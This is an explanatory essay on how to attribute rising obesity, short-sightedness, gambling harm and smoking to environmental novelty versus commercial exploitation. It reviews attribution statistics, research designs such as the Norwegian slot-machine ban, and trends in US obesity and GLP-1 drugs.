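With two causes, the Shapley split divides the 16 joint points equally, 8 to each. This is a convention about fairness that no measurement could confirm. Someone who thinks companies bear more responsibility than circumstances might give all 16 points to exploitation without contradicting any fact. The split also doesn't predict the effect of removing a cause. Exploitation's share is 10 points, but without exploitation, obesity would be 18 points lower.

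The joint effect could also have its own share, with 12 points for novelty, 2 for exploitation and 16 for the two together. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes such a method for diseases, in which the shares always add up to 100 per cent. The method depends on up to six assumptions, including that the exposures never protect anyone, and the paper calls all of them "difficult to check". Even so, a separate share for the joint effect is more informative than the Shapley split, because it shows how many cases depend on both causes.

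Each additional cause doubles the number of scenarios. If self-directed search counts as a third cause, there are eight scenarios and six possible orders of the causes. *Metabolic syndrome and liver fibrosis in nondiabetic MASLD* applied the Shapley split to five risk factors, which required estimating 32 combinations. Some factors received negative shares, and none had a share reliably different from zero.

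### The population attributable fraction

Health researchers usually report a cause's contribution as a population attributable fraction. Ferguson and O’Connell (2024), in *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package*, define it as

PAF = (*P* − *P*₀) / *P*

where *P* is the share of the population with the disease and *P*₀ is the share that would have it if the risk factor were absent. For exploitation, the invented table gives (40 − 22) / 40, or 45 per cent. This is the same removal that accounted for 60 per cent of the rise. The percentage is lower because it is a share of all obesity, including the 10 points that would exist with neither cause.

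Researchers often calculate the fraction from published figures with Levin's formula,

PAF = *p*(*RR* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*RR* − 1))

where *p* is the proportion of people exposed and *RR* is the relative risk, meaning the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. In the invented country, *RR* for exploitation is 40/22, or about 1.8. If everyone is exposed, the formula gives 45 per cent. If only half the people are exposed, it gives 29 per cent, although exploitation does just as much harm to each group that faces it.

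Estimates of *P*₀ from observational data, meaning data from ordinary life and not from an experiment, are reliable only under certain conditions. Ferguson and O'Connell list four:

1. The absence of the risk factor has a clear meaning.
2. Researchers have measured enough other characteristics that, among people who share them, exposure is as good as random.
3. Some people with every combination of those characteristics are unexposed.
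4. The statistical model of the disease is correct.

Exploitation meets the first condition poorly because its absence could mean several things. If companies stopped testing recipes on tasters, shops would still sell food, and obesity would depend on which food they sold. The alternative might be the recipes of 1950, the recipes customers would choose when calm, or today's recipes without advertising. The third condition is also difficult to meet, because almost everyone in a rich country eats some food that a company has tested for its appeal.

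The conditions for using Levin's formula are stricter still. Ferguson and O'Connell warn that it is generally biased when another factor affects both exposure and disease, even if the relative risk has been adjusted for that factor. It can also make causes appear to overlap when they don't. In an example from *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, 20 per cent of people have an exposure that doubles their risk, 30 per cent have another that triples it, and nobody has both. The formula gives 17 and 37.5 per cent, which add up to about 54, but the correct combined share is 44, because each calculation treats everyone without that exposure as if they had neither. Applying the definition directly gives 11 and 33 per cent, which add up to 44. Shares that add up to too much therefore indicate interaction only if the calculation is sound.

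Causes can also affect each other. A change in diet lowers some people's blood pressure, so Ferguson and colleagues calculate how removing one risk factor would alter the others. Novelty likewise affects exploitation, since companies would have had little reason to perfect snacks without cheap ingredients and customers with money to spare. If removing novelty would also remove exploitation, obesity would fall to 10 per cent instead of 12, and novelty's share of the rise would be 100 per cent. Exploitation's share would still be 60 per cent.

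### Three separate questions

Why obesity rose, why some people are obese while others are not, and what a policy would change are separate questions. Answering them requires different parts of the four-scenario table, and evidence about one can mislead about another.

The size of the rise is the difference between the scenario with both causes and the scenario with neither. Dividing it between the causes also requires at least one scenario with only one cause. If abundance came first and companies began to optimise food later, the natural division follows that order and assigns 12 points to novelty and 18 to exploitation. This requires the novelty-only scenario, while the Shapley split requires all four scenarios. Old health surveys can stand in for the scenario with neither cause, but smoking, work and the age of the population have also changed since then.

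Differences between people mostly occur among people who share an environment. If every shop sells the same snacks and every child sees the same advertisements, snacks and advertisements cannot explain why one child is fat and another is thin. Rose's *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* argues that when everyone in a population is exposed to a necessary cause, comparing sick and healthy people within it reveals only who is more susceptible. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with a breed of chicken that develops yellow legs when fed yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds sees yellow legs in only one, and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that breed and feeds some of the birds white corn, concludes that the trait comes from the diet.

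*Increasing Genetic Variance of Body Mass Index during the Swedish Obesity Epidemic* reports that obesity among Swedish conscripts rose from 0.8 per cent of those born in 1951 to 4.4 per cent of those born in 1983. It also estimates from twins that genes accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in body mass index. Both findings can be true because the 80 per cent concerns differences among people who lived through similar conditions, while the rise was much too fast to come from genetic change.

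Wright, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic risk for high body mass index*, compared four groups of British people born between 1946 and about 2001. At age 16, the same increase in genetic risk was associated with a body mass index 0.46 units higher in the oldest group and 0.90 units higher in the youngest, so the environment had roughly doubled the effect of the same genes. The share of variation that genes explained showed no clear, consistent change, so a researcher who looked only at that share could have missed the obesity epidemic. Wright and colleagues say that limited statistical power may be why they found no clear change in the share.

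Schwartz and Carpenter (1999), in *The right answer for the wrong question*, call it a type III error to study differences between individuals when the question is why two populations or periods differ. Obesity is one of their examples. People make the same error about exploitation when they argue that advertising cannot matter much because thin and fat people see the same advertisements.

A policy's effect is the difference between today's world and the one the policy would produce. A ban on exploitative food design would leave only novelty, so its effect is the 18-point difference between the scenario with both causes and the scenario with novelty only. Novelty's 28 points matter much less here, since few governments would make food scarce to reduce obesity. Most policies would also remove only part of a cause. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* extends the attributable fraction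 to compare current exposure with any chosen level, even if that level is above zero. If a policy protected a random half of the population from exploitation, obesity would fall by 9 points to 31 per cent.

Even this comparison may overstate what a policy would achieve soon. Ferguson and colleagues point out that "removing" a risk factor in these calculations means that it was never there. People who are already obese when a ban begins may keep the weight and the tastes they have acquired, so the full 18 points might take a generation to appear, or might never appear.

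Overlap between causes makes prevention easier, even though it makes blame hard to divide. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* makes the point that when a disease has several causes, governments have more than one way to prevent the same case. In the invented country, the government can prevent the 16 points of joint cases by removing either novelty or exploitation, whichever is easier to change, without finding out which is the larger cause.

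Some of the four scenarios are easier to observe than others. Today's rich countries have both causes, and the past gives a rough picture of life with neither. A whole country with abundant food and no exploitation is hard to find, because companies begin to compete for people's appetites as soon as people have money to spend. Trials and some of the other designs in the next section can create something close to it for a few weeks. Exploitation without novelty is the rarest scenario, because there is little profit in perfecting snacks for people who cannot afford them. Any real version of the 93 per cent for novelty or the Shapley split would therefore depend on a guessed or modelled figure for that scenario. The 60 per cent for exploitation depends only on the past, today's world and the novelty-only scenario.

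## Research designs that separate the two causes

To fill in the four-scenario table, an investigator has to find or create a setting where either novelty or exploitation is absent. There are six main ways to do this. Looking up dates is the easiest, so it usually comes first, and experiments come later. All six can mislead, so it helps to try them on failures whose cause is already fairly clear before applying them to obesity or low birth rates.

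Short-sightedness is close to a pure case of novelty. A short-sighted eye has usually grown too long, which blurs distant objects. Human eyes evolved in children who spent their days outdoors, but many children now spend their days indoors reading. The eye fails for the same kind of reason as a moth's reflex near a lamp, though the eye is not a motive. Opticians profit from short-sighted children, but they don't decide how much homework children get or how long their school breaks are.

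Slot machines are close to pure exploitation. Their owners earn more when players lose more, and an owner who replaces the machines that earn least is selecting for whatever keeps people betting. Cigarettes combine novelty and exploitation. Rolling machines made them cheap from the 1880s, and manufacturers later changed how the smoke delivers nicotine.

### Dating the failure

If a novelty arrives in one decade and companies begin to optimise it in a later one, researchers can compare three periods. Neither cause is present before the novelty arrives, only novelty is present until optimisation begins, and both are present afterwards. If the failure was already common before optimisation began, optimisation cannot have caused those earlier cases.

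*Factors associated with the high prevalence of myopia and its decrease* (Pärssinen, 2025) reviews nineteenth-century school eye tests that allow such a check on short-sightedness. The German ophthalmologist Hermann Cohn began testing schoolchildren in the 1860s and eventually examined 10,060. Across 24 academic secondary schools in Germany, an average of 58 per cent of pupils in the upper grades were short-sighted. In the top three grades of five village schools, the rate was between 1.4 and 3 per cent, although village pupils probably finished school younger. Heavy readers were therefore becoming short-sighted long before television or phones, so screen makers did not start the problem, though they may have added to it.

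The Swedish ophthalmologist Johan Widmark found that the average rate of myopia in the two highest grades of a group of Swedish schools fell from 45.3 per cent in 1882–84 to 17.4 per cent in 1904–05. He credited better lighting and print, less time spent on classical languages, and more outdoor sport. All of these changed within the same twenty years, so the dates alone cannot show which of them mattered. This is the main weakness of dating, which works only if nothing else relevant changed at the same time.

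Dates can still rule out some explanations. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* places the start of the rapid growth in cigarette sales early in the twentieth century. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, discovered in the early 1960s that treating tobacco with ammonia made nicotine easier to absorb, according to *From Tobacco Cigarettes to Electronic Cigarettes*. Ammonia may have helped Marlboro overtake its rivals, but it cannot have caused a rise in smoking that began half a century earlier. Sugar made the smoke mild enough to inhale, but its effect on sales is harder to judge because manufacturers added it early in the century, while cheap machine-made cigarettes were still spreading.

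Dating the onset of a failure is also a poor way to find its cause when the failure takes decades to develop. Someone who becomes fat at 45 may have formed the habits responsible at 15, and a dozen companies may since have launched products that could be mistaken for the cause.

### Comparing places

Some places have a novelty but a weak optimiser, because of their laws, their geography or a market too small to attract competition. The failure rate there can approximate the rate with novelty alone, while the rate in a similar place with a strong optimiser shows what happens when both causes are present. The comparison assumes that the two places would have the same failure rate if their optimisers were equally strong.

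Western Australia allows slot machines in only one casino, in Perth. The rest of Australia has almost 193,000 of them in casinos, hotels and clubs, and most people there live within a few kilometres of one. Lotteries, sports betting and most other forms of gambling are about equally available across the country. *Electronic gaming machine accessibility and gambling problems* (Russell, Browne and colleagues, 2023) compares Western Australia with the rest of the country, using a telephone survey of 15,000 adults.

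| | Western Australia | Rest of Australia |
|---|---|---|
| **Gambled in the past year** | 62.9% | 56.3% |
| **Played slot machines in the past year** | 8.7% | 17.3% |
| **Blamed slot machines most, among people harmed by their own gambling** | 15.2% | 41.3% |

Western Australians had about 65 per cent as many gambling problems per person as other Australians. A place may restrict a product that its people already dislike and would have used less anyway. That seems unlikely to explain this gap, since Western Australians gambled more than other Australians overall, but did more of it on lotteries and scratchcards, which do less harm.

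The comparison is less informative about what makes the machines harmful. Perth's machines are slightly slower, with 3 to 5 seconds between bets compared with about 2 seconds in Victoria. But people who played equally often had similar levels of problems in both places, so Russell and colleagues credited limited access rather than the slower design. They add that the design difference may have been too small to matter. Perth's machines are still optimised, so the comparison shows what happens when an exploitative product is hard to reach, not what would happen if it were redesigned.

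Only 4.5 per cent of the people the survey tried to reach took part. Only about five of the Western Australians who answered the questions on gambling problems fell into the most serious category, so the result rests mostly on milder problems.

Researchers can also compare places that differ in their exposure to a novelty. *The influence of the environment and lifestyle on myopia* compares Australian children, who spent 13.75 hours a week on outdoor activities, with Singaporean children, who spent 3.05. Short-sightedness affected 3.3 per cent of the Australian children and 29.1 per cent of the Singaporean children. The two countries also differ in schooling and much else, so outdoor time need not account for the whole gap.

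### Following a novelty as it spreads

New things seldom reach everyone at once, so researchers can compare places that already have a novelty with places that don't yet have it. Suppose one reaches a town in 2000 and a second town in 2005. Between those years, the share of adults with the problem rises from 10 to 22 per cent in the first town and from 10 to 13 per cent in the second. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, 12 − 3 = 9 percentage points. Once the second town also has the novelty, a third town that still lacks it can serve as its comparison.

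Comparing a town that got a novelty early with one that got it late measures the effect of novelty without exploitation, provided nobody has begun to optimise the novelty. The comparison assumes that the two towns would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is doubtful if novelties reach rich or fast-changing towns first. Economists have used such comparisons to study the uneven spread of contraception.

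The historical evidence on short-sightedness is rougher but supports the same conclusion. Among the Inuit, the rate rose from below 3 per cent before the Second World War to more than 50 per cent in later generations of young adults, which is too fast for genetic change to explain. Pärssinen recounts that in nineteenth-century Copenhagen, 32 per cent of students were short-sighted, compared with only 2 per cent of peasants.

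Gambling is much less suited to this design, because a new casino arrives with machines that manufacturers have already tuned elsewhere. The town is exposed to novelty and exploitation at the same time, so a study can measure their combined effect but can't separate them. Even the combined effect is uncertain. The Nordic Welfare Centre describes six studies of new casinos. Three found that gambling problems increased, and three were inconclusive.

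Estimates of harm also depend on when researchers measure it. Russell and colleagues describe an "adoption effect", in which a new gambling product first attracts the people most vulnerable to it. Later users are less vulnerable, so the rate of problems among users falls. The researchers also describe how a population adapts to gambling as people learn from one another and the novelty wears off. In either case, a study that ended after a year could overestimate the lasting harm. It could also underestimate the harm from a product whose users form harmful habits slowly.

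### Removing or randomising a cause

Removing the optimiser while leaving everything else in place would estimate the novelty-only scenario more directly. Norway came close to doing this with slot machines. In 2001 the country had about 19,000, run by more than a hundred private operators in shopping centres, grocery shops and bus stations. Their annual turnover more than tripled by 2005, from 8.6 billion to 27.8 billion kroner. After a long court case, the government removed them all in mid-2007. Mainly from 2009, a state company installed about a fifth as many new machines, which require a player card and enforce loss limits.

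During the gap, Norwegians had the same money, leisure and legal lotteries as before, but no slot machines. In *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*, Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen (2021) analysed surveys of about 28,000 people from 2005 to 2018. An average of 18.7 per cent played slot machines in 2005–07, compared with 1.5 per cent in 2008–13. Participation in gambling of any kind fell from 82.1 to 76.3 per cent.

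Removing a product can fail if people switch to substitutes, as some Norwegians did after the slot machine ban. Participation rose from 1.7 to 2.3 per cent in bingo halls and from 3.6 to 4.2 per cent on foreign gambling websites. Turnover figures in *Changes in Norwegian gambling habits and the influence of the ban*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, give a rough limit on the substitution. Between 2006 and 2008, slot machine turnover fell from 23.2 billion kroner to nothing, while all other legal gambling grew from 15 billion to 19 billion. Even if former slot players accounted for the whole increase, it would replace only about a sixth of the lost turnover. But the figures leave out foreign websites, so the true share could be higher.

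Evidence on addiction is less consistent. SINTEF's population surveys found that 0.7 per cent of people had a gambling problem before the ban and 0.8 per cent a year after it, but the surveys were so small that only a halving or doubling of the rate would have been statistically significant. *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009) followed 1,293 slot machine players through the ban and found that they gambled less and had fewer problems, with no sign that they switched to other forms of gambling.

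SINTEF also advertised in newspapers for people with gambling problems, and 22 of the callers had played slot machines. Five had stopped before the ban, nine stopped or cut down sharply because of it, and eight gambled at least as much as before, on online slots, bingo machines or poker. People who answer such an advertisement are unlikely to be typical, but the interviews suggest that removing one exploiter helps many heavy users and sends others to another. Because some exploiters remained, the ban gives a minimum estimate of how much exploitation contributes to gambling problems.

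Evidence is stronger when a suspected cause is removed and then restored. South Dakota banned its gambling machines for three months, and the number of gamblers seeking help and treatment fell quickly. *Using the Synthetic Control Method to Evaluate the Impact* reports that the number rose again when the ban ended, though not to its former level. Few other trends would have reversed both when the ban began and when it ended.

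Removing only some gambling machines often fails to reduce gambling. When Victoria took 406 machines out of some areas, 5,088 remained there, and spending did not change noticeably. South Australia also cut the number of machines, and gambling revenue rose. Players could presumably still find an unoccupied machine, so these cuts hardly changed their situation.

Assigning the cause at random is the most reliable way to make groups comparable, because any other differences between them are then due to chance. Researchers have randomised ultra-processed meals and social media feeds. Short-sightedness has no optimiser to remove, so researchers randomised part of the novelty instead.

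In Guangzhou, China, six primary schools added a 40-minute outdoor class to every school day for three years, while six others kept their usual timetable. *Risk Factors for Incident Myopia among Teenaged Students of the Experimental Class* reports that 30.4 per cent of children in the schools with the extra class became short-sighted, compared with 39.5 per cent in the others. The examiners knew which children had the extra class, and children in the other schools refused the eye drops needed for the most accurate test, as 2 Minute Medicine's *Outdoor activity linked to lower rates of myopia in China* notes. According to a commentary quoted in Medical Xpress' *Additional time spent outdoors by children results in decreased rate of nearsightedness* (2015), the effect was probably small and might not last.

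Other school trials found larger effects over one year. At a school in southern Taiwan that sent children outside during breaks for up to 80 minutes a day, 8.4 per cent became short-sighted, compared with 17.7 per cent elsewhere. A trial in north-east China added two 20-minute outdoor breaks a day. *Effect of outdoor activity on myopia onset and progression in school-aged children* reports that 3.7 per cent of pupils with the extra breaks became short-sighted, compared with 8.5 per cent of those without, but these figures come from a subsample of 391 pupils and the difference was barely significant.

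*Efficacy of outdoor interventions for myopia in children and adolescents* pooled randomised trials and found that time outdoors reduced the risk of short-sightedness by 16 per cent. A more cautious 2024 review by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, found that the rate of short-sightedness was 4.2 per cent lower after two years, with low-certainty evidence at one and three years, according to Ophthalmology 360. NZ Doctor points out that all the trials took place in Asia, so nobody knows whether the result holds elsewhere.

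The 23 per cent relative reduction in short-sightedness in the Guangzhou trial probably understates novelty's contribution. The extra class added only 40 minutes outdoors a day and left the rest of the indoor childhood unchanged, and a trial that removes a small dose of a cause usually underestimates its full effect. The contrast between Cohn's village schools and his academic schools suggests that novelty's total contribution is far larger.

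Randomising individuals can also miss effects that spread between people. A teenager who leaves a social media service while all her friends stay may lose company, but she might have been happier if they had all left together. In Guangzhou, the researchers randomised whole schools, and in Norway the machines disappeared for everyone, so both studies included at least some of these effects.

### Changing one feature

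Investigators can also keep a product on sale and remove only one feature that its makers tuned. The altered product approximates the novelty-only scenario for that feature. This assumes that the feature works independently of the others, but makers often tune features together.

Slot machines have many features that may exploit players' motives. They pay out unpredictably, allow bets every few seconds and play celebratory sounds when a player wins back less than the stake, an outcome known as a loss disguised as a win. Drawing on the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll's 2012 study of machine gambling, Russell and colleagues describe an absorbed state that players call "the zone", in which they may lose track of time and money. The researchers note that causal evidence about single features is fairly weak because the features are hard to test in realistic settings.

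Norway unintentionally ran such a test when it banned banknote acceptors on slot machines, a year before it removed the machines. Players then had to use coins. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes a study by Hansen and Rossow, who surveyed about 60,000 teenagers. After the ban, teenagers used slot machines 20 per cent less often, and the share with gambling problems fell by 20 per cent. According to *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling*, the proportional fall was about three times as large among those who had gambled at least 80 times a year as among those who had gambled at least 20 times.

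In another study, researchers made a milder change, limiting machines to notes of $20 or less, and the 779 participants gambled just as they did on ordinary machines. The two results are compatible if the effect comes from having to stop and find change. The Norwegian study also had no comparison country, so another change in the same year could have contributed to its result.

For cigarettes, the obvious feature to change is nicotine, which makes them addictive. Trials give smokers cigarettes that look and burn like ordinary ones, and are still cheap, convenient and machine-made, but contain much less nicotine. In a six-week trial of six doses, smokers on the lowest dose (0.4 milligrams per gram of tobacco) were more likely than those on the highest to try to quit in the following month. *A review of the evidence on cigarettes with reduced addictiveness potential* also describes a follow-up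 study in which very low-nicotine cigarettes did not help smokers abstain during a practice attempt to quit. A secondary analysis estimated that they would have helped if everyone had smoked only the cigarettes provided.

Three problems make these trials hard to use for attribution:

- The participants were already smokers, and most were not trying to quit. A low-nicotine cigarette might matter far more to a teenager who has never smoked, since it could prevent the habit from forming.
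- Participants can buy ordinary cigarettes whenever they like. *The effects of reduced nicotine content cigarettes on biomarkers of nicotine* gradually cut nicotine from 11.6 to 0.2 milligrams per cigarette over 18 weeks. Of 188 smokers with a current or past mood or anxiety disorder, 76 per cent completed that phase.
- Tobacco naturally contains nicotine. A cigarette without it removes more than manufacturers added, so the trial does not show what a cheap but unengineered cigarette would have done.

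The first two problems make exploitation look less important than it is, and the third makes it look more important. To isolate the effect of the engineering, researchers would have to compare modern cigarettes with cheap ones that have ordinary nicotine but no ammonia or other additives affecting delivery. One study came close by comparing cigarettes with different ammonia levels, and it found no difference in smokers' blood nicotine. But *Spectrophotometric determination of ammonia levels in tobacco fillers* notes that none of the cigarettes in that study had very low ammonia.

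### Reading company records

Company records help to answer the three questions about selection, measure and gain that identify exploitation. They can also show which feature an experimenter should vary and the date from which to count exploitation. They do not provide estimates for any of the four scenarios.

Internal documents can reveal a company's original aim and how it changed, as the history of ammonia in cigarettes shows. According to documents described in *Method for the Determination of Ammonia in Mainstream Cigarette Smoke*, Philip Morris started by trying to make a sturdier form of reconstituted tobacco sheet, which manufacturers make from tobacco scraps. Any effect on smokers was then a by-product. The company later found that ammonia releases nicotine in a more easily absorbed form, and used this to develop cigarettes with less tar and nicotine that still satisfied smokers.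 Once the company kept ammonia for its effect on smokers, the by-product became exploitation. Rivals analysed Marlboro and adopted ammonia too.

Records can also show what a company knew and did not publish. *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives* recounts how researchers used documents released through lawsuits to find that Philip Morris had measured ammonia in the smoke of test cigarettes and left the results out of its published report. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018) compared the company's internal documents with its public statements from around 2000, when it first admitted that nicotine is addictive.

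Using company records as evidence assumes that they are reasonably complete and that the people who wrote them were right about what they had achieved. The tobacco archive exists because courts forced companies to hand over documents, and few other industries have faced anything similar. Biscuit makers may therefore have incriminating memos that researchers have not been able to read. Employees may also exaggerate how well a feature works in order to impress their managers. The records on ammonia are good evidence that the company wanted faster nicotine delivery, but the blood test results leave it unclear how much difference the ammonia made.

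### A checklist for judging an attribution

Someone who reads that food companies, phones or modern life "cause" some percentage of a failure can ask:

1. Is the percentage a share of the rise over time, of the differences between people, or of what a policy would prevent?
2. Which two scenarios did the researchers compare, and did they observe both or guess one?
3. What exactly did people have in the version "without exploitation"? A missing machine, a slower machine and a machine without a note slot are different comparisons.
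4. Was the failure already common before the accused party began to optimise, or in places where it hardly operates?
5. What else changed at the same time?
6. When the cause disappeared, what did people use in its place?
7. Had the participants already formed the habit, and did the study last long enough for it to fade?
8. Did the change reach whole communities or only scattered individuals?
9. If the researchers found no effect, could their study have detected one of a plausible size?
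10. Is there evidence that the engineered feature works, apart from evidence that a company wanted it to?

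## Obesity across countries and decades

Applying these designs to obesity requires a record of when and where people became fat. One of the best comes from the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), whose staff weigh and measure a sample of the population. Adults count as obese if their body mass index is 30 or more. The survey's forerunner found that about 13 per cent of American adults were obese in 1960–62. Pew Research Center's *6 facts about obesity and weight loss drugs in the U.S* (2026) reports 22.9 per cent for 1988–94, 30.5 per cent for 1999–2000 and 42.4 per cent for 2017–18.

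### The recent US decline and weight-loss drugs

The long rise in obesity among American adults seems to have stopped. *US child, teen obesity rates reach record high* (Kekatos and Premaratne, 2026) reports that 40.3 per cent of adults were obese between August 2021 and August 2023, but that rates for children and teenagers were the highest on record. NHANES, the national health survey, weighs only about 5,000 people in each round, and the fall in the adult rate was not statistically significant, as Food Fix's *Is obesity really dropping, as Kennedy claims?* points out.

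Two larger but less careful sources also show a fall in obesity. *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (Witters, 2026) reports the latest results from Gallup, a polling company that asks people their height and weight. Epic Research's *GLP-1 Use Has More Than Quadrupled Since 2021* (2026) uses patients' health records, which leave out people who seldom see a doctor.

| Source | How it obtains weights | Earlier rate | Latest rate |
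|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES | Staff weigh people | 42.4% (2017–18) | 40.3% (2021–23) |
| Witters | People report their own | 39.9% (2022) | 36.8% (2026) |
| Epic Research | Health records | 42.3% (spring 2021) | 40.7% (early 2026) |

People tend to describe themselves too favorably in surveys, which may explain why Gallup's rates are lower. Gallup argues that its trend is still informative because its method has stayed the same.

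The obvious explanation for the decline is GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide, which imitate a gut hormone and reduce appetite. In Gallup's polls, the share of adults taking drugs for weight loss rose from 3 per cent in 2024 to 11 per cent in 2026. Epic Research found that GLP-1 prescriptions rose from 1,884 to 8,819 per 100,000 patients over the period in the table.

The decline was also largest where people used the drugs most. A study of 16.7 million adults found that obesity fell in 2023 for the first time in more than a decade, and epocrates' *U.S. adult obesity rates decline for the first time* (2024) reports that the fall was largest in the South, which had the highest rate of GLP-1 dispensing. CBS News reports that in Gallup's 2025 data, obesity fell most among people aged 40 to 64, who also used the drugs most.

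Enough people take the drugs to account for the whole decline. Obesity fell by 3.1 percentage points in Gallup's polls, which the drugs could explain if a little over a quarter of current users had dropped below the obesity threshold. In the health records, the same calculation gives a little under a quarter of the additional patients with prescriptions. Neither share is implausible for drugs that often reduce weight by a tenth or more, although many users start far above the threshold and some were never obese. HealthDay's *CDC* (2026) reports that about two in five users don't take the drugs as prescribed, partly because of cost and availability. Since nobody assigned the drugs at random, a change in diet could still have contributed.

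Even if the drugs caused the entire decline, that would not show why Americans became fat, because the drugs reduce appetite whether cheap food or engineered food overstimulated it. In the four-scenario table, the obesity rate with both novelty and exploitation should come from 2017–18, before the drugs were widespread.

### Eating more or moving less

Two things were new in the invented country, plentiful food and little need for physical effort. In *Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum*, McGrosky, Luke and colleagues (2025) tested how much the reduced need for effort matters by comparing 4,213 adults aged 18 to 60 from 34 populations on six continents. The sample included Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya, Siberia and Bolivia, and people in industrial countries.

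Participants drank water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. Researchers tracked how quickly each form left the body over 7 to 14 days to calculate how much carbon dioxide each person produced and therefore how much energy they burned. The same method also measures body fat.

People in richer populations burned more energy in total because they were bigger. After adjustment for body size, age and sex, total expenditure was about 6 per cent lower in the most developed populations than in the least developed, mainly because people used less energy at rest. The energy they used in activity was not significantly lower. The Hadza burned about as much for their size as Americans and Norwegians. *Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity* (Pontzer, Raichlen and colleagues, 2012) had reported a similar result from an earlier comparison with Western adults.

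Men in the most developed group had 12.5 percentage points more body fat than the hunter-gatherers. Among men, a difference in energy expenditure as large as the biggest gap between economic groups was associated with a difference of only about 1 percentage point in body fat. McGrosky and colleagues conclude that lower energy expenditure accounts for at most a tenth of the increase in body fat and body mass index that accompanies economic development, and that eating more is about ten times as important.

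This makes desk jobs and cars an unlikely main cause, but the study inferred food intake indirectly, reasoning that because participants' weight was stable, those who burned more must also have absorbed more. It also compared different people at one time, and it cannot rule out subtler effects of inactivity, such as worse regulation of hunger. Body mass index overstates the increase in body fat with development, because much of its rise came from bigger bones and muscles, a sign of healthier growth.

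Several researchers have estimated how many extra calories Americans' weight gain required. In *Increased food energy supply is more than sufficient to explain the US epidemic of obesity*, Swinburn, Sacks and Ravussin (2009) used measurements of energy expenditure to predict weight from the food supply, after allowing for waste. From the growth in the food supply since the 1970s, they predicted that adults would gain 10.8 kilograms. Adults gained 8.6 kilograms, so a fall in activity was not needed to explain the gain. The researchers estimated that adults' intake rose by about 500 calories a day.

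*Quantification of the effect of energy imbalance on bodyweight* (Hall, Sacks and colleagues, 2011), which Swinburn co-wrote, gives a smaller figure. Its model accounts for the body burning more as it grows heavier. On an average day, Americans ate only about 7 calories more than they burned, but staying at their new weight required about 215 calories a day more than in the late 1970s. The paper's rule of thumb is that each permanent change of about 24 calories a day eventually changes an adult's weight by one kilogram, with half the change in the first year and nearly all of it within three.

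A surplus of 215 calories is roughly a can of cola and a handful of crisps. Either novelty or exploitation could easily produce it, so we cannot identify the cause from its size.

### Cheap calories and less cooking

In *Why Have Americans Become More Obese?*, Cutler, Glaeser and Shapiro (2003) attribute most of the rise in American obesity to food taking less time to prepare. Vacuum packing, better preservatives, deep freezing and microwave ovens let factories do work that people used to do in kitchens. In 1965, married women without paid jobs spent more than two hours a day cooking and clearing up. By 1995, the same tasks took less than half as long.

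Chips show how quicker food preparation changes diets. Few people made them at home, because they had to peel, cut and fry the potatoes and then deal with the oil. Once factories did the peeling and cutting, Americans could have chips in minutes. They ate about 30 per cent more potatoes in 1995 than in 1977, and almost all of the increase was in chips and crisps. The extra calories in the American diet came mainly from snacks, as one would expect if the effort of preparing food had discouraged people from eating between meals. Groups that saved the most time on food preparation, such as married women, also gained the most weight.

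Most of this is novelty or self-directed search. Manufacturers chose packaging that kept food edible, and customers wanted to cook less. But the same factories let companies test flavours and sell one recipe to millions, so the evidence on preparation time doesn't rule out exploitation after the 1970s. Cutler and colleagues also acknowledge that cheaper preparation can harm people with poor self-control, even though a lower price normally benefits buyers.

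Oosterlinck and Segers (2026) report in *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* that ultra-processed foods, the industrial formulations in group 4 of the NOVA classification, cost about $0.40 to $0.60 per 100 calories in the United States between 2004 and 2016. Unprocessed foods cost $1 to $1.40. Someone short of money may buy the cheaper calories whether or not manufacturers have engineered them to taste better.

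Cuba before 1990 is about as close as a real country comes to novelty without exploitation. The state distributed most food, Soviet trade kept sugar and fuel plentiful, and there was almost no commercial food advertising. Franco, Orduñez and colleagues (2007), in *Impact of Energy Intake, Physical Activity, and Population-wide Weight Loss*, report that about 14 per cent of adults were obese when the Soviet Union's collapse cut off supplies. Average intake fell from 2,899 to 1,863 calories a day between 1988 and 1993. The share of physically active adults rose from 30 to 67 per cent, and obesity halved to 7 per cent.

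So in Cuba, an ample supply of plain food without competing brands raised obesity to about the American level of the early 1960s. But Cuban shops offered little choice, and food there was never as cheap relative to wages as in the modern United States. The Cuban rate is therefore more likely to underestimate than overestimate the obesity that abundance alone would cause in America.

### The Pacific islands

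Writers on obesity often cite the Pacific islands as places where people became fat when income and imports arrived, before food companies took an interest in them. Nauru, an island of a few thousand people, was among the richest countries per person in the 1970s thanks to phosphate exports. Its people largely replaced fishing and gardening with imported rice, flour, sugar and tinned meat. Surveys in the mid-1970s found diabetes, which obesity makes more likely, in about a third of adults. Nauru's market was hardly large enough to repay the cost of designing recipes or advertising for it.

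Samoa has better records of weight. Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Trends in diabetes and obesity in Samoa over 35 years*, found that 28 per cent of men and 44 per cent of women were already obese in 1978. By 2013, the figures were 53 and 77 per cent. Mutton flaps and turkey tails, among the most notorious imports to the region, involved no engineering. They are fatty offcuts that people in exporting countries seldom wanted, and traders sold them in the islands because they were cheap.

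The description fits local marketing but only partly fits engineered food, because the corned beef, biscuits and soft drinks came from companies that had already refined them for larger markets. The dates are not enough to separate the effects of the offcuts from those of the soft drinks. The usual body mass index threshold also overstates obesity among Polynesians, who on average have more muscle and less fat than Europeans with the same index.

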